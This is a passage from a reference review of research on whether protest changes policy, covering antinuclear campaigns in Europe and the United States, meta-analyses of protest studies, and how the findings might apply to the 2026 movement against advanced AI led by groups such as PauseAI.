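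| France | No | Yes | Site occupations, large demonstrations | 16 months | 0% |

The tactics fit Kitschelt's expectations fairly well, although some Americans also occupied sites. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. The delays and cancellations correlate much more closely with a government's ability to carry out its decisions than with its openness. Swedish activists had the best access. An antinuclear party led the government from 1976, and the country held a referendum in 1980. But 58 percent of voters chose one of two options that let Sweden finish its twelve reactors and close them later. Arne Kaijser calls this the referendum that preserved nuclear power in his chapter of Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*.

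Kitschelt had only one country for each combination of features, so any other difference between the four could also explain the results. He considered one alternative explanation, that governments protect nuclear programs more firmly where the domestic energy industry is weak, but answered that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power.

Felix Kolb tested the theory on 18 countries. Openness had almost no relationship with the share of reactors a country gave up. The relationship became significant only when he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where activists were trying to keep nuclear power from starting at all. In both groups of countries, the best predictor was how deeply political parties disagreed about nuclear power. The strength of the movement was not a significant predictor by itself.

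However, Kolb's index counts federalism and strong courts toward openness, whereas Kitschelt treated them as obstacles to carrying out decisions. West Germany therefore scores 8 on Kolb's index and Sweden scores 2, although Kitschelt considered Sweden the more open of the two. Kolb's result for the 14 countries is better read as evidence that a movement gains from having many places to block a program.

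### Wyhl, Brokdorf and Malville

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village in southwestern Germany. Police removed them, but within days several thousand people had retaken the site. Some came from across the Rhine in France, where the anti-nuclear movement was then stronger.

A court also helped the occupiers. In West Germany a lawsuit against a building permit normally stopped work, but officials could order construction to go ahead in the public interest. That March, judges in Freiburg withdrew such an order because they did not believe a delay would cause a power shortage. The occupation lasted most of the year, until the protesters, the state government and the builder agreed on a moratorium.

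Wyhl remained a regional dispute, and the national parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign. A few weeks after the vote, officials revealed that they had licensed a reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg. They had delayed the announcement until the builder's equipment was on the site and police had closed it off. About 10,000 people gathered, and some fought the police. The dispute became national news, and state branches of both governing parties turned against nuclear power. Officials issued no construction licenses for new reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

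A larger protest in France achieved nothing comparable. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Malville. The march ended in a battle with police, and one protester died. The movement never fully recovered, and the government did not change its plans. Kolb attributes the difference between France and West Germany mainly to their political parties. The French Socialists were divided on nuclear power, but they treated it mostly as a question of who should own and profit from the industry. In West Germany, proportional representation meant that the new Green Party could threaten the governing parties even if it won only a few percent of the vote.

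The courts also differed. French opponents sued over more than fourteen plants between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost, partly because France had no nuclear law with clear safety principles that a judge could apply. West German and American opponents won temporary halts, but when Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a license. Even a lost case could help opponents. West Germany's highest administrative court upheld the Wyhl permit in 1985, but by then the state government had said it did not need the plant, and it was never built.

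Kitschelt's theory explains changes over time poorly, a weakness that Honda also stresses. French institutions were much the same in 1985 as in 1977, yet the movement had nearly disappeared. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* (1995), trace its collapse to 1981, when the Socialists, the activists' only powerful ally, took office and continued the nuclear program they had promised to change.

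### Protest after Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. If disasters cause protest directly, neighboring countries should have reacted similarly. Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak tested this by counting the antinuclear protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries.

Protest rose sharply in West Germany, and Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in the number of participants. Protest did not increase in the Netherlands.

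German activists were well placed to respond to the accident. They were already campaigning against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before. They had a powerful ally in the Social Democrats, who were by then in opposition and had been against the plant since 1984. The federal and Bavarian governments still insisted on the plant, so activists had a decision left to fight.

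With an election weeks away, the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with little to demand. The Swiss government did much the same in October with a disputed reactor at Kaiseraugst. In France every major party supported nuclear power, and the authorities claimed, almost unchallenged, that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border. At one bridge over the Rhine, German officials kept children off the grass while French officials on the other side declared the local lettuces harmless. The West German government also tried to reassure people, but state and local authorities contradicted it by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables.

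Radiation may explain part of the pattern. Average doses were higher in West Germany and Switzerland than in France and the Netherlands, and so was the level of protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could measure exposure reliably in the first weeks and that parts of France had extremely high readings. They add that large crowds gathered at Brokdorf, where little radiation fell, while nobody marched at the two Dutch plants.

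The accident affected public opinion more evenly across countries than it affected protest. Hofrichter and Reif (1990), in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community*, found that it had a clear and lasting effect on attitudes to nuclear power in every member country. A disaster can apparently change people's minds without an existing movement, but it is much less likely to lead to mass protest.

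Koopmans and Duyvendak make the bolder claim that public opinion followed policy. In France, which built slightly more nuclear power than it had planned, opponents went from 2 points ahead of supporters in 1978 to 3 points behind in 1987. In Denmark, which built none, opponents went from 3 points behind to 49 ahead. People may come to accept a policy they can't change. But opinion also influenced policy. The Danish prime minister halted the nuclear program in 1976 after polls showed strong opposition, and Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987, before their government closed its last reactors.

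### Costs, falling demand and canceled plants

The main rival explanation is that electric utilities canceled reactors because they no longer needed them or could no longer afford them. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year before the oil crisis of 1973. A utility that expected this growth to continue would have planned for demand to almost double in ten years, roughly the time it took to build a reactor. Demand rose by only about a quarter over the next decade. Utilities eventually canceled every American reactor ordered after 1973, and orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

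Britain is good evidence for this view. In 1974 it planned to get 43 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Its antinuclear movement was very weak, but by 1988 it got only 19 percent. Koopmans and Duyvendak accept that problems inside the industry caused most of the British delays. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* says public opposition considerably affected European planning. It also reports that between 1973 and 1979 the forecast of nuclear capacity for 1985 fell from 160,000 megawatts to 71,000. But demand forecasts fell in the same years, so the drop doesn't show how much the opposition contributed. Kolb's percentages have the same problem, because they include plants that utilities might have canceled anyway.

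Kolb answers that protest helped make reactors uneconomic. Lawsuits lengthened construction, and officials demanded more safety work so that their permits would survive in court. Delay is expensive because the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. If a utility had borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor at 10 percent interest, a delay of 86 months, the American average, would add almost $1 billion in interest, and the French average of 16 months would add about $140 million. A 1981 estimate put the cost of German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 if court orders and changing safety rules had not delayed construction. The estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, and the industry had reason to blame its opponents.

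Utilities also slowed construction when demand weakened, so protest did not cause every delay. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Falling demand would have affected both, so the comparison helps to separate its effect from that of environmental politics. The evidence is only suggestive, because those states may also have regulated reactors more strictly for other reasons.

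Protest and falling demand probably reinforced each other. A reactor that opened on time in 1977 was likely to keep running, but one delayed by lawsuits was still unfinished when demand forecasts dropped, and its owner could save money by abandoning it. Energy companies may also have contributed. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that construction delays grew in democracies after 1986 and that the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves, which she attributes to the companies' political influence.

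Falling demand can't explain why Austria abandoned its reactor at Zwentendorf, because the plant was already finished. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open it, 50.47 percent said no, and it never opened. The governing Social Democrats had called the referendum because they expected to win it. Most leaders of the conservative opposition argued for a no vote, although their party took no official side. Kolb thinks the antinuclear movement would have lost without their support. Activists had made the plant controversial enough to need a vote, but party competition probably decided the result.

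### Germany's exit and the return of nuclear power

The German movement's largest victory came decades after Wyhl. Kitschelt expected activists in closed systems to try to change the system itself, and many West German activists helped found the Green Party. The Greens joined the federal government in 1998, and a 2002 law limited how long reactors could run. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010 but reversed that decision months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Germany shut its last three reactors on April 15, 2023.

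Governments elsewhere have reversed many of the decisions that antinuclear movements won or welcomed. Sweden closed six of its twelve reactors but abandoned its 2010 deadline for closing them all. In 2023 its parliament voted to lift its limit on the number of reactors. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required the country's reactors to close. Italy's government approved a bill the same year to allow new reactors, although voters had rejected them in 1987 and 2011. Denmark, which ruled out nuclear power in 1985, has begun to study newer reactor designs. Austria has kept its ban, which it wrote into its constitution in 1999.

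Much of this change is due to concern about climate change and the loss of Russian gas after 2022, neither of which had much to do with the movement's strength. But new laws don't bring nuclear power back quickly, because a reactor takes many years to build. Friedrich Merz, who became Germany's chancellor in 2025, has called his country's exit a mistake, but the former operators are dismantling the reactors and do not plan to restart them.

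## What reviews of the whole literature find

Several researchers have tried to combine the evidence on protest and policy across movements. They reach very different conclusions, partly because they include different studies and count results differently.

### How often advocacy affects policy

In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed articles testing whether political parties, interest groups and social movement organizations affect policy, all published in leading sociology and political science journals between 1990 and 2000. Burstein and Linton found an effect no more than about half the time. Grossmann (2006), in *Institutionalized Pluralism*, described their review more favorably, saying it found a substantial impact in most studies, especially for organizations that represented widely held views.

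The main weakness of tallying statistically significant results is that it counts every other result as a failure of advocacy. If advocacy always had a small effect, but each study had only a 50% chance of detecting it, about half the studies would find no significant effect, and a reviewer would conclude that advocacy works half the time.

Later reviews are no more encouraging. *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (Burstein 2019) examined every test of such theories in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018. The 19 theories predicted the data correctly just over half the time. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) covers articles in 68 journals that estimated the influence of both public opinion and advocacy, and concludes that most often neither influences policy. It also finds that the articles made almost no effort to generalize, so nobody knows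 whether the result holds for democracies as a whole.

Reviewers also disagree about whether public opinion accounts for the apparent influence of organizations. *The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2010), a review of articles in eleven journals, found that controlling for opinion generally made no difference. *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020) concludes that estimates of influence probably do depend on whether studies control for opinion, as well as on how researchers measure advocacy and on how little advocacy many issues receive.

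Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles on 54 movements, published between 2001 and 2009 in the top four sociology journals and the specialist journal *Mobilization*. All but four movements had at least one positive relationship with a political outcome. The reviewers judged the influence strong or moderate in 38 cases.

Counting articles with "at least one" success accounts for some of the gap. Suppose each article tests four measures of a movement's strength, such as membership and the number of protests, and each measure has a 50 percent chance of showing an effect. If the tests are independent, about half of them will succeed, but about 94 percent of articles (1 − 0.5⁴) will have at least one success.

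### Social Change Lab's review

In 2022 Social Change Lab published six months of research on protest, which combined reviews of earlier studies with polling, interviews and a cost-effectiveness analysis. The literature review covered mostly recent movements in North America and Western Europe with at least 1,000 active participants. The group rated its confidence in each claim by the number of sound studies that supported it, counting seven or more as strong evidence and three to six as medium. It had medium confidence, based on five studies, that protest movements can shift votes by 2 to 5 percent, and low confidence that they can influence policy.

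A critic objected online that this rule can be used to support anything. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless tactic, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance, and the evidence would count as strong under the rule. James Ozden, Social Change Lab's founder, replied that the report had described the method badly. The team had looked for every relevant study, whatever its result, and all five voting studies found an effect in at least some circumstances. If each study had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the probability of five false positives would be about 3 in 10 million.

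That calculation assumes that each study had only one chance to find an effect and that no null results went unpublished. Researchers can usually choose among several outcomes, control variables and subgroups. If those choices produced a publishable effect 30 percent of the time when no real effect existed, about 17 attempts would be enough to yield five positive studies. One of the five, on 30 European countries, is weak support because it found no overall relationship between protest and the governing party's losses, and reported one only for Western Europe.

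### Pooling the natural experiments

*Do Protests Work?*, the 2025 review whose study ratings appeared earlier, was stricter. It excluded laboratory experiments and ordinary comparisons between places, which left five natural experiments, on the Tea Party, the 1968 riots, Black Lives Matter, the Women's March and Earth Day. It then dropped the Black Lives Matter study from its averages because of the failed placebo tests.

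Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies reported votes per protester in a comparable form. Together they imply that an extra 1 percent of the population at a protest raises the vote share of the protesters' side by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. The reviewer was 90 percent confident that protests work in certain contexts.

The average is weak because it rests on only two studies. The Women's March study has the smaller standard error and about three quarters of the weight, but the reviewer rated its quality only medium. The studies also measured different outcomes, the Republican vote in one and the vote for women and minority candidates in the other. The review's model put the risk of a protest backfiring at practically zero because it had only two results, both positive, from which to estimate how much the effects of protests vary. The reviewer warned readers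 not to take that figure too seriously.

### Fifty studies of climate protest

*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025), by Laura Thomas-Walters and three co-authors, reviews 50 studies for the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication. The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, describes these studies as among the most rigorous on the subject, though deciding which studies are rigorous depends a good deal on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers found strong evidence that climate activism moves public opinion and media coverage in its favor, though this varied with context and tactics. They rated the evidence on voting and on what politicians say about climate change as moderate.

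Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that the reviewers saw no sign of backfire, even from disruptive tactics. Whether that is right depends on what counts as backfire, because disruption consistently made the activists less popular and, in the French experiment, reduced support for climate policy. The review's real-life evidence of a radical flank effect comes from the survey around Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, but news of a UN climate summit may explain much of the change in that survey.

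### What 120 academics think of disruption

Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports a survey of 120 academics, mostly sociologists and political scientists. They rated "the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics" highest among tactical and strategic factors in a movement's success. Their views on disruption depended heavily on the issue. For issues with high awareness and high support, such as climate change, 69 percent thought disruption effective, compared with 30 percent for issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccines. They split 48 to 42 percent on issues with neither high awareness nor high support, such as the treatment of farmed animals.

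Yet 45 percent of the academics in Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023) also agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect. Social Change Lab, which helped run the survey, suggests that the academics had different disruptive tactics in mind. The wording may also explain some of the apparent contradiction, because the questionnaire counted media coverage and recruitment among the signs that a climate protest had been effective. An academic could therefore call a blockade effective and still think that it reduced public support for the movement.

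The sample is the survey's weakest point. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* and a later reply explain that the team listed about 100 academics whose papers it admired or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the team asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. The academics had also read many of the same studies as the reviewers, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Some doubted that the questions had general answers. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave every intermediate goal the same rating because he considers movements "radically contextual." Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin answered as if the questions concerned a left-wing American group.

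### Reviewers with a stake

Several of these reviewers had reason to hope that protest works. Thomas-Walters is an activist with Extinction Rebellion in Britain, and Ozden co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study that her review cites. Social Change Lab began as a project to find out whether protest is a cost-effective way to bring about social change, and it asks readers for donations to continue that work. *Do Protests Work?* discloses that its author donated in 2024 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests for a halt to AI development, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

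Climate Emergency Fund has the most direct interest, since it pays for the kind of protest it reviews. Its 2026 review cites a study by Burgess and colleagues, which found that people's views on climate change strongly predicted how they voted in 2020. The fund infers from this that protests which build support for climate action help to elect sympathetic politicians. But the finding doesn't show whether protest changes people's views, which is disputed.

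Social Change Lab's tie to a protest group does not make its review wrong. *Do Protests Work?* criticized the lab for overstating several studies, including the one on Black Lives Matter, but broadly accepted its confidence ratings. Burstein and Linton had no comparable tie, but academics have expectations too. According to *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, researchers usually expect advocacy to affect policy and are disappointed more often than not.

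### Errors that pooling does not remove

Combining studies reduces the error that comes from small samples. It does nothing about an error that all the studies share.

*Do Protests Work?* tested for publication bias by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell from 12 points to 6.4, with a standard error of 4, and was no longer statistically significant. The reviewer considered this test harsh, and nobody knows how many null results researchers have left unpublished. Among laboratory experiments on protest in a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, published ones found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in dissertations and conference papers. The gap disappeared after the researchers controlled for features of the protests.

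Researchers also prefer to study famous movements. In the articles that Amenta and colleagues collected, 24 of the 54 analyses concerned labor, Black civil rights or feminism, three of the four movements that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Only 3 of those 24 found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the other 30, including one that found a negative effect. Ozden acknowledges that almost nobody has studied small protests, though most protests are small, and thinks the most effective movements are at least ten times as effective as typical ones.

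Many studies measure a proxy for policy, such as votes or public opinion. None of the five natural experiments recorded whether a legislature adopted what the protesters wanted. One of the pooled averages in *Do Protests Work?* uses survey answers about environmental spending in place of votes. Averaging more such studies gives a more precise estimate of the effect on votes or opinions, but doesn't show how much the law changes as a result.

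Timing causes a similar problem. Participants in a survey experiment usually answer within minutes of reading about a protest, so combining fifty experiments could give a very precise estimate of a reaction that fades by the next week.

Nearly all the natural experiments rely on weather. Suppose that a protest adds 1 point to a party's vote, and that wet weather lowers the party's vote by another point for reasons unrelated to protest, the kind of side effect Jonathan Mellon warned about. Each study would then estimate the protest's effect at about 2 points. Pooling five of them would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about twice the true effect.

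All five also took place in the United States, and their results may not hold in other countries. Similar antinuclear campaigns, for example, ended very differently in the United States and France.

### How a positive average and a null result can both be right

Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons compared American counties with and without protests across fourteen protest waves and found almost no effect on voting intentions. Their finding is compatible with the estimate in *Do Protests Work?* of how many votes each protester wins.

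In a county of 300,000 people, a vigil of 30 is 0.01 percent of the population. At 12 points for each 1 percent of the population that protests, the vigil would raise the vote share of the protesters' side by 0.12 points, and a march of 600 would raise it by 2.4 points. If nine counties hold a vigil for every one that holds a march, the average gain is about 0.35 points. Gethin and Pons could not rule out a 0.7-point fall in willingness to vote for Trump, so they would not detect an effect that small, and their null result would be consistent with the pooled estimate.

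The pooled figure gives an implausible result when applied to an entire movement. More than 4 million people, about 1.3 percent of Americans, joined the first Women's March. At 12 points for each 1 percent of the population, the march would have moved the vote by about 15 points, but the Democrats' share of the national House vote rose by only about 5 points between 2016 and 2018. The figure describes what happened when good weather made some local crowds a little larger than others.

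An accurate summary of the evidence has to specify which protests and which outcome it covers. Larger local crowds at two famous American protests probably won votes for the protesters' side. Most large waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022 drew attention for a few weeks and had no measurable effect on policy views.

### The cases side by side

The table sets the main cases in this reference next to one another. "Points" are percentage points.

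| Case | Tactic | Design | Outcome measured | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to bring down governments, 1900–2006 | Mostly unarmed or armed struggle | Comparison of 323 campaigns | Whether the campaign reached its goal | Success for 53% of nonviolent and 26% of violent campaigns | Missing failures, and nonviolence may be likelier where regimes are weak |
| Old-age pensions, 1930s and 1940s | Clubs, petitions, election campaigns | Comparison of states and of senators | State pension programs, a Senate vote | More spending and more support in the Senate | Too few states to test combinations of conditions |
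| Vietnam War | Marches, riots | Time series | Congressional votes on the war | Marches brought more votes, riots a larger pro-peace share | The war drove both protest and votes |
| Black-led protest, 1960s | Peaceful protest, riots | County comparisons, rainfall | Democratic presidential vote | +1.6 points for peaceful protest, −1.6 to −7.9 for riots | White voters were already leaving the Democrats at different speeds |
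| Los Angeles riot, 1992 | Riot | Difference-in-differences | Vote on school funding | +4.9 points nearby | Only two elections to compare |
| Mississippi, 1960s | Local organizing | Comparison of counties | Poverty funds, Black officials, school segregation | More funds and officials, but more white flight to private schools | Organizers did not choose counties at random |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Permitted rallies | Rainfall | Republican House vote | +1.55 points where it stayed dry | Neighboring counties share weather |
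| School strikes in Germany, 2019 | Weekly strikes | Difference-in-differences | Green vote | +0.76 points per standard deviation of protest | Towns with strikes also had active groups |
| Fourteen American waves, 2017–2022 | Mostly marches | Before and after, county comparisons | Online attention, policy views, voting intentions | Brief attention, and a clear shift in views only after Floyd's murder | Missing crowd counts, and slow effects |
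| Climate blockades and attacks on art | Disruption | Survey experiments | Views of activists, issue and policy | Activists less popular, mixed effect on policy support | Reactions measured soon after reading |
| GM crops in Europe, from 1996 | Pressure on retailers, crop raids | Comparison with the United States | Products on sale, crop approvals | Products withdrawn, no approvals for six years | Mad cow disease and other national differences |
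| Nuclear power, 1970s and 1980s | Site occupations, lawsuits, referendums | Comparison of countries | Reactors delayed or given up | From 0% of planned reactors given up in France to 40% in the United States | Falling demand for electricity |

The studies closest to random assignment mostly measure opinions and votes. Studies of what governments built, paid for or banned usually had to compare a limited number of states, counties or countries that differed in many other ways. *Do Protests Work?* included only the strongest designs, so it had no evidence on legislation to review. Burstein and Linton could count hundreds of policy decisions, but only by including studies that cannot separate an organization's influence from the conditions that made it strong.

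## Whether the findings apply to a movement about AI risk

Since 2023, small groups have marched in London, San Francisco and other cities to demand limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is PauseAI, an international group that wants companies to stop training the most powerful AI systems until there is good reason to think people can control them. Many of its members believe that AI could cause human extinction. In a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no research on how to mobilize people around AI governance. Most advice to the movement therefore draws on studies of other causes.

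The table compares the conditions behind the main findings with those of the AI movement. Where the last column is "none," only analogy supports applying the finding to AI.

| Condition | Finding from other movements | AI movement in 2026 | Does it carry over? | Evidence from AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nearly all campaigns above 3.5 percent of the population brought down governments | Wants regulation or a treaty | No | None |
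| Size | Larger local crowds won votes, and politicians responded more to large protests | Marches of a few dozen to about 1,000 | Partly | Crowd counts, but no measured effects |
| Signal | Turnout can tell politicians what citizens have experienced | Marchers have not experienced the danger they fear most | Partly | A minister's reply to researchers' warnings |
| Images | Filmed violence against unarmed people brought coverage and sympathy | Orderly marches and few visible victims | Mostly not | Online searches after a suicide |
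| Opinion | Protest raises salience more easily than it changes sides | Most people already want rules | Yes | Polls and message tests |
| Target | Campaigners pressed a few companies that feared losing customers | A few companies, which fear falling behind rivals | Partly | Cases with narrower demands |
| Time | Lasting local groups influenced how officials carried out laws | Most groups are a few years old at most | Probably | None |

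### A treaty instead of a new government

PauseAI's British branch wants an international treaty that would pause the training of the most advanced models, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS on a November 2026 march. The 3.5 percent threshold does not apply to such a demand, since the governments concerned would stay in office and have to act together.

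Studies of pensions, the Vietnam War and nuclear power are closer to the AI case, because those campaigners also wanted decisions from governments that stayed in power. The finding that protest affects the agenda more easily than the law probably applies to AI too. But a treaty is harder to win than a law, because several governments must agree on a text, ratify it and check that the others comply. The best-studied movements sought national decisions, so the idea that marches can help to produce a treaty on AI rests on analogy.

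One marcher compared a pause in AI development to the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell other refrigerants instead, much as supermarkets could sell food without GM ingredients. An AI company that stopped training larger models could keep selling its existing ones, but it would give up the product it expects to earn the most from. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point to another precedent, the movement of the 1950s and 1960s against the spread of nuclear weapons, which they credit with international treaties. They add that its members remembered the Second World War and knew what a destroyed city looked like. People campaigning about AI risk have no comparable memory of an AI catastrophe.

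### From two protesters to about a thousand

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The marches have since grown.

| Date in 2026 | City | Main demand | Reported crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | A global pause and citizens' assemblies on AI | About 300 at its peak |
| March | San Francisco | A pause by all leading companies at once | Nearly 200 |
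| September 17 | San Francisco | An end to the "AI race" | About two dozen |
| November 21 | London | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| December 5 | London | Regulation and democratic control of AI | Hundreds |

Counts of the same march can differ widely. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates the February crowd at 300 at its peak and reports one organizer's total of 500 for the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, gives "thousands." For November 21, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports hundreds, while CiudadCCS reports about 1,000. The San Francisco figures come from Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) and Torrez's *'Stop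 the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). The December figure comes from Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

Even the highest plausible figure is much smaller than the protests that researchers have studied. The smallest of Gethin and Pons's fourteen American waves, against war with Iran in January 2020, had at least 12,000 participants. Adjusted for population, that is about 2,500 people in Britain, two and a half times the largest estimate for November. All but one of the fourteen waves left policy views almost unchanged. Reaching 3.5 percent of the British population would take about 2.4 million people. The marches grew from 300 to 1,000 people in the nine months between February and November. At that rate they would reach 2.4 million in about five years, but such growth rarely continues for so long.

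Small marches may still have some influence if they surprise politicians, as Lohmann's model implies. A crowd of 1,000 could matter more for a cause that drew two people three years earlier than for one that usually fills Trafalgar Square. No one has measured whether British politicians reacted this way.

### What experts add to a crowd

A protest can show a minister how many people are worried about AI and how worried they are, but not whether they are right. Few marchers have private evidence that a future system would escape human control, just as British shoppers had none about the safety of genetically modified soy.

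AI researchers can test the systems themselves. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned that the chance of human extinction within a decade was greater than 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Such a warning is more credible from someone whose employer sells the technology, since it could damage the company. Skeptics instead suspected a marketing ploy, Foot reports, presumably because a dangerous product also sounds like a powerful one. The 10 percent figure is also a judgment that nobody can check against past cases, the way an engineer can check an estimate of how often pumps fail. Similar estimates from several researchers are weaker evidence than they seem if they all rely on the same tests and arguments.

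The September warnings seem to have helped PauseAI UK gain supporters. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after the warnings and news reports of AI agents hacking companies. On September 15 campaigners protested outside Downing Street. The same day, Foot reports, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that ministers should "heed the warnings" from the people who build AI. Her speech is some evidence that politicians listen to experts, but it can't show how much the hacking reports or the protests influenced her.

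Earlier warnings had less effect on the public. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a statement by prominent figures about the risk of extinction from AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, it got a lot of media attention, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. The 2026 warnings may have worked better because people had just read about AI systems doing something dangerous.

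### Few pictures of victims

The protests that changed American views most followed a filmed killing, and civil rights organizers relied on footage of police attacking peaceful marchers. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 essay by a member of Social Change Lab, names the lack of a galvanizing event as one reason no mass movement had formed. The hacking incidents of 2026 came closer, but they had no victim viewers could see.

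Harm to a child can raise public interest in regulating AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Parents could easily imagine this happening to their own children. But a law that protects children from chatbots may do nothing to slow the training of more powerful systems.

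The London marches were orderly, and in Wasow's model peaceful protest with restrained police usually gets less coverage. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that MIT Technology Review covered the February march. Novelty may have made up for the lack of conflict, but that advantage will fade if marches become routine. A disaster would bring more attention, but Chernobyl led to mass protest mainly where a movement already had a pending decision to fight.

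### Common concern, low priority

People protesting about AI start with an unusual advantage, because most people already agree that AI needs rules. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong. The essay also reports that 89 percent of Britons want an independent regulator with real powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* describes a poll in which 39 percent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent saw it as an opportunity. Respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and fewer would probably support a full pause that made the services they use worse or more expensive.

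Far fewer people treat AI as a priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), an estimated 9 percent of Britons named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and 58 percent named climate change.

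If most people already agree, campaigners have more to gain from raising salience than from persuasion. Raising salience is also the most reliable effect of protest, so this finding probably applies to AI better than the other findings do. But the attention that American protests attracted lasted weeks or at most a few months.

It is unclear whether worry about losing control of AI is growing. Trippenbach and his co-authors say it has held steady at around 60 percent, while the LessWrong essay cites Seismic Foundation figures that show a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The difference may be due to the questions people were asked, and both sets of figures predate the events of September 2026.

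### Which messages make people act

Social Change Lab has run the most direct test of how to mobilize people about AI. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one or more harms, with 11 arguments in all, and measured their willingness to act. The LessWrong essay *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) reports that environmental damage scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and, in last place, extinction at 14. The scale appears to set the strongest argument at 100, so the scores rank the arguments but don't show how many people each would move. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

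Anger, not fear, was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. But the researchers randomly assigned the arguments people received, not how angry they felt, so people who were ready to act may have been angrier to begin with.

Trippenbach and his co-authors tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Jobs and children were the strongest themes in their test, but jobs did only moderately well in Social Change Lab's. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about AI in warfare. The harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most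 willing to act on.

Social Change Lab's funders include Climate Emergency Fund, and Rogers, a researcher at the lab, urges climate organizers and funders to take notice of the result. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far its hopes could affect the analysis. The news may have affected people's answers more than the lab's hopes affected the analysis. The lab noticed that anger about child safety rose in the week when a scandal over sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok peaked.

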